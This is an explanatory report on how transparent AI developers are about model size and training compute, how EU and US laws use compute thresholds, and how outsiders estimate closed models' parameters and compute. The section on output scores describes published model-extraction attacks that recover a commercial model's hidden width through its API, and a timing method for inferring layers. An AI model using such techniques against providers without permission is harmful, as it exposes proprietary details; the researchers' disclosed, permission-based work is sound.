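| Google | 11% | 0% |
| xAI | 11% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 0% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral | 0% | 0% |
| Midjourney | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 26% | 38% |

Anthropic earned its one point for model information by naming the models that its model derives from, so it did not disclose a size either. Only IBM and Writer gave the compute used in the final training run. Wan and colleagues also found that companies were most secretive about the models that probably took the most compute, according to estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training.

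The average score across all 100 indicators fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but much of that fall may be due to changes in the index. Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the indicators, made others stricter and left only nine unchanged. Fewer companies also wrote reports on their own practices for the index, with seven doing so in 2025 compared with 14 in 2024. Still, there were some clear reversals. AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that training its model took 6.0 × 10²³ FLOP, but a year later it gave no such figure for its new model.

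IBM's perfect scores show that a company can publish this information and stay in business. IBM disclosed that its Granite 3 model with 8 billion parameters cost about $10 million to build, including $2 million for the final pretraining run. But a company selling small models to businesses has less to lose than one competing to build the most capable model, so secrecy may still be useful to OpenAI.

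The scores can also understate what outsiders know. DeepSeek lost points for not stating its total training compute, but outsiders can estimate it with the 6ND rule.

### Practice in late 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic now publish some loss figures, but they still withhold the sizes of their models. The table compares them with two more open developers, DeepSeek and Marin:

| | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Loss |
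|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld | Chart by date |
| Anthropic | Withheld | Withheld | Under 10²⁶ FLOP for most 2026 models | Chart |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion, 49 billion active | 33 trillion | About 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, from 6ND | Bits per byte for base models |
| Marin's largest model | 535 billion, 23 billion active | 18 trillion | About 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Forecasts and results |

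Microsoft has published the details of its scaling ladder, which makes it more open than OpenAI about how it plans a model. Even open-weight releases sometimes come with little explanation. Stanford HAI reports that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, and that Google published its Gemini 2.5 report so late that British lawmakers questioned the delay.

China's leading open-weight developers necessarily reveal a model's size by releasing its weights. Users also need the architecture to run the model, so they know how many experts it has and how many process each token.

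Releasing a model's parameters does not reveal its training data, though, or how long it trained. DeepSeek chose to publish its token count. In the 2025 index, DeepSeek and Alibaba each scored 17% for explaining how they acquired their data, below Anthropic's 25%. Overall, DeepSeek scored only 32 out of 100 and Alibaba 26. Outside evaluators can therefore learn much more about the size and design of a Chinese open-weight model than about its training data.

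### What Europe requires

The EU's AI Act gives officials a right to much of the information that developers keep from the public. *Annex XI* (2024) of the Act lists what every provider of a general-purpose AI model must document, including the model's architecture, the number of parameters, and the computing resources used for training, such as the number of FLOP.

Developers must keep these documents up to date but have to provide them only when the EU's AI Office or a national authority asks, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains. The Act requires officials to protect any trade secrets in them. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI provides a standard form for this documentation.

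A developer must also give details of its model, including the architecture and parameter count, to companies that build the model into their own products (European Union, 2024, Annex XII). There is an exception for confidential business information, which may let a developer withhold the parameter count.

The public gets much less information. Developers must publish a summary of their training content, following the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), but no similar rule requires them to publish the parameter count or training compute. The code of practice has so far done little to fill this gap. Wan and colleagues found that companies that signed it scored slightly higher on the index, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. But the index covered models from before the code was final,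 so it is a poor test of the code's effect.

### Europe's compute thresholds

The Act imposes stricter duties on developers of models that pose a "systemic risk", including assessing and reducing that risk and reporting serious incidents. Article 51 presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. The two weeks can start before training, because the duty also applies once a developer knows that a model will exceed this threshold. A developer can calculate this in advance from the number of parameters and tokens it has chosen.

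DeepSeek-V4-Pro's estimated pretraining compute is just 3% below the European threshold, and the 6ND rule can be off by more than that. Cumulative training compute counts toward the threshold, so post-training could also push the model over it. Outsiders can see that DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a borderline case because they have the numbers needed for the estimate, which they don't have for closed models.

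The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The European Union's *Annex XIII* (2024) lists what the Commission must consider, starting with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset, and the training compute. All three therefore count in law as evidence of what a model can do.

Size and compute thresholds can classify the same model differently. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) quotes a recital (an explanatory passage in the Act) under which a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general-purpose. The Commission's later guidelines instead use a threshold of 10²³ FLOP of training compute for models that generate text, images or video. Training a billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 1/800 of that threshold.

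### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times Europe's threshold. The total includes any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Some duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. According to Rijo, these companies must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger. Neither duty involves publishing a parameter count. New York adopted the same compute and revenue thresholds when it amended its RAISE Act in March 2026.

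The American and European thresholds differ greatly in practice. With 104 billion active parameters, Kimi K3 would reach the European threshold after about 16 trillion tokens of pretraining and the American one after about 160 trillion. Epoch AI counted 33 models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP in June 2025, and Rijo notes that far fewer are above 10²⁶.

Even some of the most capable models may be below the American threshold. If Sam McCandlish's statement about Claude's training compute includes post-training, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 don't meet California's definition of a frontier model. Anthropic would still have duties under the law if it had trained any model above the threshold. His statement also leaves unclear which Claude models exceed Europe's lower threshold, because "less than 10²⁶" could be above or below 10²⁵.

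### Gains that the thresholds miss

Lawmakers like compute thresholds because compute is easy to count and hard to fake, as Rijo puts it. Large training runs also need scarce chips and a lot of energy, which governments can track. But a threshold is useful only if training compute predicts well what a model can do. Caputo (2025) argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that this link was weakening. He thought pretraining might be running short of text and that companies were turning to other methods, such as longer reasoning.

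The warning about pretraining now looks premature, since METR's analysis of OpenAI's loss curve describes a recent acceleration. Caputo's point about other methods has held up better, but the thresholds still apply to some of them. Reinforcement learning is a form of training, so the compute used for it can count towards the total, and California's law explicitly includes it.

Computation used to answer questions is a bigger problem. A 10,000-token answer from DeepSeek-V4-Pro takes about 10¹⁵ FLOP, so a million such attempts at a hard problem would take about 10²¹ FLOP. That is one ten-thousandth of the European threshold, and none of it counts as training. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) similarly argues that, within limits, a smaller model can make up for less pretraining by using more computation to answer. It recommends regulating AI companies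 and cloud providers as well as individual models.

Better training methods weaken fixed thresholds too. Suppose, for illustration, that they halve the compute needed for a given level of ability every year. Three years after a model crosses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, a developer could build an equally capable one with 1.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that developers can reach comparable ability with much less compute through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It also cites the researcher Sara Hooker, who considers fixed thresholds shortsighted because the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing".

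The thresholds still have some use despite these objections. *Beyond Training* (2026) rejects the idea that training compute determines what the most advanced models can do, but it reports a growing view among researchers that thresholds work as a first screen. A large training run is a good reason for officials to examine a model, but they have much less reason to ignore a model just because its training run was small.

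Europe's law allows for this by letting the Commission designate a model regardless of its training compute. But officials have limited time and must first notice the model. Caputo therefore expects the 10²⁵ threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because it gives them a definite place to start.

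## Estimating a closed model's parameter count from outside

A closed model's answers, speed and price all depend partly on its size. Researchers have tried to estimate size from each of these, usually after calibrating their method on open-weight models. Published estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 range from 1.4 trillion to 46 trillion parameters.

### Running a scaling law backwards

Soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, one forecaster tried to infer its parameter count from its MMLU score of 86.4%. A straight line through earlier models' losses and MMLU scores implied a loss of about 1.85 for GPT-4. The forecaster combined this with an outside estimate of GPT-4's training compute, 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a guess that OpenAI had used 1 to 10 trillion training tokens, then compared these figures with the Chinchilla results to reach an estimate of 300 to 500 billion parameters.

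Unofficial reports later that year said that GPT-4 was a mixture of experts with about 1.8 trillion parameters, about 280 billion of them active for each token, and that OpenAI had trained it on about 13 trillion tokens. If the reports are right, the earlier estimate was too low by a factor of roughly four to six.

The forecaster mistakenly assumed that GPT-4 was a dense model like GPT-3. Dividing training compute by six times the number of tokens gives only the number of active parameters. With 13 trillion tokens, the result is 282 billion, which matches the reports. The forecaster's estimate was fairly close to the number of active parameters, but the calculation could not reveal the other 1.5 trillion.

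The loss contributed very little to the size estimate, which came almost entirely from the guess about training tokens. At this compute, Chinchilla's published formula predicts a loss of 1.83 for a model with 100 billion parameters and 1.85 for one with a trillion, and nobody can infer a loss from an exam score to within 0.02.

### The width behind the output scores

A model's outputs can reveal one of its dimensions exactly. In the last step of a prediction, the model multiplies its final vector by a matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. If the vector has 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the 100,000 scores can't vary freely, because the model calculates all of them from the same 4,096 numbers.

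A tiny model shows why this matters. Suppose its vector has two numbers, x and y, and its vocabulary has three tokens, with scores of x, y and x + y:

| Prompt | x | y | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 | 2, 1, 3 |
| Second | 0 | 4 | 0, 4, 4 |
| Third | 3 | −1 | 3, −1, 2 |

The third score is always the sum of the other two, so if we plot each list of scores as a point in three-dimensional space, all the points lie on a plane. An outsider who sees only the scores can tell from the plane that the hidden vector has two numbers.

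*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) and *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) independently showed that this method works on commercial models. Both groups collected the scores for many different prompts. At first, each new list of scores adds a new direction. Once there are as many lists as the vector has numbers, every further list is a combination of earlier ones. Rounding errors make this only approximately true, so the researchers looked for the point at which the contribution of each extra direction drops sharply. The number of directions before that drop gives the model's width.

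The method is very accurate on open models. Carlini and colleagues tested it on six, the largest with 65 billion parameters, and their estimate of the width was off by at most one for five of them. The exception was the smallest GPT-2 model, whose width they estimated as 757 instead of 768. They found that this model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

Researchers measured the widths of five OpenAI models with the company's permission. The widths were 1,024 for ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002. OpenAI confirmed all five results but asked the researchers not to publish the widths of the other two, both GPT-3.5 models.

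Finlayson and colleagues guessed that GPT-3.5 Turbo's width was 4,096. The drop came between 4,600 and 4,650, but they reasoned that developers usually choose powers of two and that any corrupted outputs would raise the count. *Inferring the model dimension of API-protected LLMs*, a post explaining the method, gives about even odds that the width is 4,608 instead, because that number divides up well among the processing units of Nvidia's A100 chip.

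Estimating size from width takes more guesswork. For a dense model with 32 layers, the rule of 12 × layers × width² gives 6.4 billion parameters at a width of 4,096 and 8.2 billion at 4,608. The method doesn't reveal the number of layers. But most known models of this width have about 7 billion parameters, so Finlayson and colleagues thought that GPT-3.5 Turbo probably had a similar number of active parameters. If it was a mixture of experts, its total could be several times higher, and the width wouldn't show by how much because it doesn't depend on the number of experts.

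A developer could also fake the width. Carlini and colleagues made the smallest GPT-2 model look 1,024 wide by adding dimensions of random noise too weak to change its predictions materially.

### What timing still reveals

Commercial services never gave customers full lists of scores. Both groups reconstructed them using two features. The services showed the log probabilities of a few likely tokens, and customers could raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. OpenAI and Google restricted these features after Carlini and colleagues warned them. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most commercial providers now show only the log probability of the token the model produced.

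Ellis and colleagues developed NightVision, a method that works with this limited information. They use strange prompts, such as mixtures of scripts and symbols, that make a very wide range of next tokens plausible. They sample each prompt many times, and eventually the same set of tokens appears after most of the prompts. This gives them a smaller table of scores from which to estimate the model's width.

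They estimate the number of layers from the time a model takes to start answering. With a very long input, most of that time goes into comparing the input's tokens with one another, so

time ≈ α + β × layers × (input length)² × width.

Timing open models gives values for α and β, which can then be used to solve for the closed model's number of layers. If the closed model has a standard design, its width and number of layers together give a parameter count.

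In tests on 32 open models, the estimated width was off by 23% on average. Four estimates were exactly right and another eight were within 10%. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, the estimated parameter count was off by an average of about 53% when the researchers supplied the true width, and about 65% when they used their own estimate. For smaller models, the error was often above 100%.

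These errors would be tolerable for a model about which nothing else is known, but the largest model tested had only 30 billion parameters. The researchers also timed the models on a setup they controlled, whereas a commercial service may split a model over many chips or queue requests. The method typically needs about 400 billion tokens for each model, which would cost $400,000 at an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens.

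### How many facts fit in a parameter

A large model can recall facts that it couldn't work out by reasoning, such as the year a small museum opened. It must store these facts in its parameters, and each parameter can hold only a limited amount of information. In experiments, language models have stored about 2 to 3.6 bits of knowledge per parameter.

This sets a minimum size. If a model knows F facts, each containing b bits of information, and can store c bits per parameter, then

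N ≥ F × b / c.

A founding year contains about 9 bits of information if there are 500 plausible years, since 2⁹ is 512. Suppose a model has stored a billion such facts (an invented number), or 9 billion bits. It needs at least 2.5 billion parameters if each stores 3.6 bits, or 4.5 billion if each stores 2 bits. The 2.5 billion figure is the safer lower bound because it assumes more efficient storage.

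Such a direct count is infeasible for the largest models. To prove that a model has at least a trillion parameters, an evaluator would have to show that it knows 400 billion such facts. Researchers therefore test a small sample of facts and compare the results with those of open models.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity. Some ask when an institution was founded. Others ask for a computer scientist's field and one paper, system or colleague connected with them. Six reference models of increasing size determine the levels. For example, a question belongs to level three if the third model gets it right and the second doesn't.

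Accuracy on these questions rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of total parameters. The first version of the paper, in April 2026, fitted this line to 89 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Size explained 92% of the variation in their scores. The paper then used the line to estimate the sizes of closed models, including 9.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 and 5.3 trillion for Claude Opus 4.6. These estimates spread widely online.

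Ordinary benchmarks are much less suitable for estimating parameter count, because small models keep getting better at them. Li found that, among models of the same size, scores on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, rose by about two percentage points a month. Scores on the obscure facts rose by about 0.1 points a month, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A line relating obscure-fact scores to size in older models should therefore still work for newer ones.

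### The dispute over the 9.7 trillion

Two outside researchers soon reran the code behind these estimates. They found a mismatch between the code and the paper, and many bad questions.

The program did not follow the scoring rule described in the paper, which subtracted a point for each wrong answer and nothing for declining to answer. Small models guess a lot, so they should have had negative scores on the hardest levels, but the program raised every negative score to zero. This made the small models look better and the fitted line flatter.

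On a flatter line, a given lead in accuracy corresponds to a much larger difference in size. A lead of ten percentage points meant 4.8 times as many parameters in the original fit, but 2.3 times as many after the corrections. GPT-5.5 scored well above most of the open models, so its estimated size was very sensitive to the slope.

The researchers also removed 131 questions that were ambiguous or had wrong answers. A quarter of the questions about computer scientists used a name that more than one researcher shared. One question, about the highest mountain in Bangladesh, had an outdated answer.

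With both corrections, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell from 9.7 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion, with a 90% range of 256 billion to 8.3 trillion. The estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from 5.3 trillion to 1.4 trillion. But the new line fitted the open models less well than the old one, with size explaining 82% of the variation instead of 92%. The researchers took their result as evidence that the method was unreliable and warned readers not to treat 1.5 trillion as GPT-5.5's true size.

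Varying the penalty, the treatment of negative scores and the choice of calibration models produced estimates for GPT-5.5 ranging from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. Several versions of the method fitted the models of known size well but gave different estimates for GPT-5.5, so a good fit couldn't show which estimate was right.

The revised paper drops the penalty, so the score is the share of facts a model gets right, with some partial credit. It uses 1,311 questions and 93 open models. Li now estimates 4.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion, and 1.6 trillion for Opus 4.6, with a range of 503 billion to 5.1 trillion. When he left out each open model in turn and predicted its size from the others, 72% of the predictions were within a factor of two and 86% within a factor of three.

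Those tests are weaker evidence about the largest closed models. The calibration set has open models at only two very large sizes, about 1 trillion and 1.6 trillion parameters, so the estimate for GPT-5.5 extends the line well beyond the data.

Refusals can make a model look smaller than it is. Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points to the score, so a model that loses five points by declining to answer looks about half its actual size. The estimates for Claude Opus, without extended reasoning, were about 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6, 538 billion for 4.7 and 236 billion for 4.8. Li doesn't think the models shrank. The later versions declined to answer far more often, so their estimates are better read as lower bounds.

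For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in the knowledge test scores, compared with 41% for active parameters. This is probably because a fact can be stored in an expert that most tokens never use. Knowledge tests therefore help estimate total parameters, which a calculation from training compute misses, but they are little help in estimating how many parameters are active.

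### Lower bounds from famous books

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) tests models on texts that almost every developer has in its training data, rather than on obscure facts. Nikolić gives a model a fragment of 4 to 24 words from one of 37 texts, such as *Alice in Wonderland*, the Bible or the US Constitution, and asks for the next word. Larger models have memorized more of these texts, so they get more words right.

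He combines the results into one score and fits a curve relating that score to parameter count across 19 dense open models. When he left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the others, every prediction was within a factor of two of the true size. He therefore divides the estimate for a new model by two to get a lower bound. He also compares the new model with each dense one. If it does significantly better than a model with 405 billion parameters, for example, he takes 405 billion as another lower bound. The final figure is the higher of the two bounds.

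For 16 open mixtures of experts, the bound was never above the true total parameter count, but it was often far below it. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro has a trillion parameters, and its bound was 111 billion. WizardLM-2 has 176 billion parameters, but the curve gave an estimate of 302 billion before the division by two. That is hard to reconcile with the theory behind the method, that a mixture of experts can't memorize more than a dense model with the same total. Halving the estimate brought the bound below the true total in this case, but that margin of safety may not always be enough.

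The bounds for closed models include 433 billion for Claude Opus 4.6, 405 billion for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 111 billion for both GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. Nikolić suggests that OpenAI has kept its models at a fixed size and improved them in other ways, while Anthropic and Google have made theirs larger. The bounds are weak evidence for this. MiMo-V2-Pro has a trillion parameters and its bound is also 111 billion, so GPT-5.4 could be just as large.

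These results are consistent with the higher estimates from factual questions. The figure of 433 billion parameters for Opus 4.6 is a lower bound, so the model could still have 1.6 trillion, or even 5.3 trillion. The bound makes a much smaller Opus unlikely, and the test behind it doesn't depend on obscure facts or on a second AI system to grade the answers.

### Prices

Larger models cost more to run, so a model's price may also indicate its size. In *Estimating the Scale of Closed-Source Large Language Models from API Pricing*, Premoli, Foà and Bertolotti compared the sizes of open models with the prices providers charged per million input tokens in April 2026. Among models released in 2026, the correlation was 0.80, and a power law explained 58% of the variation.

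The power law gives enormous sizes for closed models. Opus 4.6 cost $5 per million tokens, which implies 46 trillion parameters, with a range of 14 to 150 trillion. That estimate is 16 times the size of Kimi K3. GPT-5.4 cost $2.50, which implies 11.5 trillion. The estimate quadruples when the price doubles, even if the provider raised the price only to increase its profit.

The method also produces some implausible estimates. GPT-5.2 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 but was estimated to be more than six times larger, because Premoli and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each year. GPT-5.2 Pro, which cost $21, was estimated at 145,000 trillion parameters. They call that figure likely inaccurate and suggest that the price includes a premium unrelated to size. GPT-5.2 Pro is probably not much larger than GPT-5.2, since Li reports that it did only 0.8 percentage points better on factual questions.

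Open models' profit margins are a poor guide to those of closed models. Any hosting company can offer an open model, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of running it. Only Anthropic and its partners can sell Claude, so they can charge much more than it costs them. Anyone who estimates Claude's parameter count from a curve relating open models' prices to their sizes will mistake that extra profit for extra parameters.

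### Speed and batching

Speed is more directly tied to size, because a chip has to read the active parameters from memory to generate each token. Suppose a group of chips can read 25 trillion bytes per second, each parameter takes up one byte, and a customer receives 100 tokens per second. The chips can then read at most 250 billion parameters per token, so the model can't have more active parameters than that.

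An outsider knows only one of these numbers, the 100 tokens per second. If the provider stores each parameter in half a byte, the limit doubles to 500 billion. If it also uses twice as many chips, the limit doubles again. Many providers also have a small model draft several tokens, which the large model checks together, so reading the parameters once can yield more than one token.

Batching mainly affects the cost. A provider can read the parameters once to generate a token for each of many customers. Suppose the chips cost $20 an hour (another invented number) and every customer still gets 100 tokens per second. A million tokens then cost the provider $56 with one customer and 87 cents with 64. The same model could therefore be expensive or cheap to run, depending on how many people use it at once.

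In a mixture of experts, different customers' tokens use different experts, so the chips may have to read most of the model to process a large batch. The speed then depends on a number between the active and total parameter counts. Li says estimates based on speed, prices and hardware costs are uncertain by a factor of two or more. That range is narrower than the one for his own method, but it assumes that the outsider knows the hardware reasonably well. Estimates based on price alone are much more uncertain.

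### Leaks and rivals' claims

Some estimates of a closed model's size come from public claims by individuals. In April 2026, Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, made public claims about the sizes of Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus. A rival may know more than the public, because engineers change jobs and companies share suppliers, but may also be repeating an outside estimate. Musk also has a commercial interest in the comparison, because xAI looks more efficient if people believe that Claude is much larger than xAI's models.

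Someone's claim about a closed model's size is about as useful as one more rough estimate without an error range. It is more useful if it is specific enough to check. For example, "Opus" could mean any of several versions, and "size" could mean total or active parameters. Agreement with another estimate supports the claim only if the speaker didn't get the number from that estimate.

The unofficial reports about GPT-4 were more specific, and their numbers fit outsiders' earlier estimate of its training compute. This is some evidence for the reports, although someone could have invented details to fit the estimate. CNBC's numbers for PaLM 2 were better supported because they came from internal documents.

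### The estimates side by side

The table shows estimates of total parameters, with 90% ranges in brackets for the revised knowledge test. The last column divides the highest estimate by the lowest, leaving out the lower bounds.

| Model | Knowledge test, April 2026 | After outside corrections | Knowledge test, revised | Lower bound from famous texts | Price | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
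| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.3 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 1.6 trillion (0.5–5.1) | 0.43 trillion | 46 trillion | 33× |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.0 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 0.7 trillion (0.2–2.4) | – | 46 trillion | 62× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.7 trillion | 0.7 trillion | 0.8 trillion (0.2–2.5) | 0.41 trillion | 17 trillion | 25× |
| GPT-5.4 | – | – | 1.1 trillion (0.3–3.4) | 0.11 trillion | 11 trillion | 10× |
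| GPT-5.5 | 9.7 trillion | 1.5 trillion | 4.7 trillion (1.5–15.1) | – | – | 7× |

The price estimates account for most of the spread and deserve the least weight. Without them, the estimates for each Claude model differ by a factor of three to six. But the estimates in the three remaining columns are all based on the same set of questions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

The famous texts and the revised knowledge test together suggest that Opus 4.6 has between about 500 billion and 5 trillion total parameters. This range rules out a small model but is too wide to show whether Opus 4.6 is larger than Kimi K3.

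## Estimating training compute and efficiency from outside

A model's training compute depends on both its parameter count and the number of training tokens, so even an exact parameter count isn't enough to calculate it. Outsiders estimate training compute from whatever they can learn about the data, the chips or the results. With a good estimate, they could start to work out how much of a model's strength comes from using more compute and how much from using it more efficiently.

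### Counting operations or counting chips

*Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models*, by Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, describes two methods. One is to count the operations that training requires, which for a language model amounts to the 6ND rule. This works well for open-weight models whose developers also disclose the number of training tokens.

The other method uses the hardware:

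C = number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilization.

A chip's peak speed is the maximum FLOP per second listed in its specifications. Utilization is the share of that speed the chip achieves in training. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Epoch AI gives 30% to 50% as typical for large runs spread over many chips. Sevilla and colleagues recommend assuming 30% for language models, though they say they are unsure which figure is best.

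Peak speed also depends on the number format, the number of bits the chip uses to represent each number. An Nvidia A100 can perform 312 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit formats common in training, but only 19.5 trillion in the standard 32-bit format. Assuming the wrong format could put an estimate off by a factor of 16. When a developer doesn't disclose the format, Epoch AI assumes the most likely one.

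### GPT-4 from its chips

According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, leaked data analyzed by the research firm SemiAnalysis suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. With 95 days, a 16-bit format and 35% utilization, the calculation is

25,000 × (95 × 86,400 seconds) × (3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second) × 0.35 = 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The unofficial figures of 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion tokens give the same result under the 6ND rule. The match is encouraging, but both sets of figures come from leaks and may simply share a source.

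The next table shows how much the answer changes if the inputs are wrong. The range for days is from the leak, the range for utilization is Epoch's, and the range for chips assumes that "around 25,000" could be off by a fifth.

| Input | Range | GPT-4's training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 20,000 to 30,000 | 1.8 to 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Days | 90 to 100 | 2.1 to 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Utilization | 30% to 50% | 1.9 to 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
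| All three at once | | 1.5 to 4.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The last row assumes that all three errors point the same way. If they are independent, a more realistic range is 1.7 to 3.4 × 10²⁵, so the highest plausible value is twice the lowest. This range is much narrower than those for closed models' parameter counts, and it puts GPT-4 clearly between the European and American legal thresholds. But it depends on the leak being accurate. If some of the 25,000 chips were doing other work, for example, the estimate is too high.

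Estimates can differ much more without such a leak. Transformer reports that some people thought xAI had completed a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP by 2025, while others put it closer to 10²⁶.

A company's total stock of chips can at least show which training runs are implausible. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them, probably more. Such a run would have used around half of OpenAI's chips for three months. Josh You thought that would have been irresponsible when OpenAI also needed chips to serve customers and run experiments.

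### Imputing compute from test scores

For some models, outsiders know neither the number of training tokens nor the hardware. When Epoch AI compared compute trends in China with those elsewhere, it had no training compute estimates for 11 models of particular interest, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it imputed their compute from benchmark scores.

The simplest version of this method fits a line to the scores of models whose compute is known. Suppose such models score 60 on average at 10²⁴ FLOP and 70 at 10²⁵, so each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points. The estimate for a closed model that scores 75 would then be 10^25.5, or about 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

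This assumes that the closed model's developer uses compute about as efficiently as the others. If its methods are three times as efficient, the model took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Because of this assumption, imputed figures can't be used to compare developers' efficiency. They are also unreliable for models with extensive reinforcement learning, which can raise scores greatly with little compute.

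### GPT-5 after GPT-4.5

A model's version number is a poor guide to its training compute. OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-number generation of GPT, and at that rate GPT-5 would have taken more than 10²⁷ FLOP. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 very likely took less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

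Epoch's explanation is that OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models. Until recently, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. Around September 2024, new methods for training reasoning models made additional post-training much more useful. Epoch estimates that these methods let a developer cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch's example, a model that would have cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train could be matched by one that cost $20 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train, about a ninth of the total. Epoch warns that the tenfold figure is based on limited data and varies by benchmark.

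OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself because each attempt at a task during reinforcement learning takes longer and costs more with a larger model. It would also have needed more experiments and more post-training data, at a time when it was under pressure from competitors, especially Anthropic, whose models were better at coding. Epoch concludes that OpenAI instead scaled up post-training on a smaller model as far as it could in the time available.

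These figures cover only the final training run. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development, which includes experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, even though it took less to train. There is also no agreed way to account for synthetic data. If a large model generates training text for a small one, the estimator has to decide whether to include the large model's training compute in the small model's total.

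OpenAI's loss curve later gave another reason not to rely on version numbers. As thezvi points out, it shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart, and puts GPT-4.5 close to GPT-5.5. This fits Epoch's account, although loss also depends on data and methods. Epoch expected OpenAI to return to larger runs with GPT-6, but OpenAI has not published the compute figures needed to check this.

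### Anthropic's ceiling and an earlier guess

Outsiders rarely find out how accurate their estimates are. One exception came in 2025, when Anthropic contacted Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, after he published an article on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a note reproduced by Simon Willison, Mollick reported that it was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Assuming an Nvidia H100 rented for $2 an hour and ran at 35% utilization, $30 million would have paid for about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is slightly less than the estimate for GPT-4, which was nearly two years older.

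In December 2026, Sam McCandlish stated that most Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, a claim that covers many more models. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) attributes the same statement to Kaplan's article on Claude's loss curve. The figure apparently includes post-training, which was clarified on Twitter according to backslashN (2026) in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform*.

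Vladimir Nesov, who has published detailed estimates of model sizes and training runs, had guessed that Anthropic initially trained Opus 4.x with about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. He revised this guess in a reply to backslashN. The table gives his figures, with the number of tokens and the compute calculated from them:

| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
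| Tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Number format | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Chips, as a number of H100s | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Training compute, from 6ND | 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

Nesov had assumed a fixed number of tokens per parameter, so any error in the parameter count also affected the number of tokens. Compute then grows with the square of the parameter count:

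C = 6 × N × (tokens per parameter × N).

Cutting the parameters by 31% therefore halves the compute, and halving the tokens per parameter halves it again. The revised figures are also consistent with the hardware, since 25,000 H100s at 40% utilization could perform 7.3 × 10²⁵ operations in about 85 days.

Nesov estimated the parameter count partly from what Anthropic earns on each answer. He had assumed that chips running Claude achieve 60% to 70% of their potential, and now thinks it may be about 40%. At lower utilization, each answer costs more to generate, so a smaller model can explain the same costs. The number format mattered because chips typically work about twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit, and he had expected Anthropic to use the faster format.

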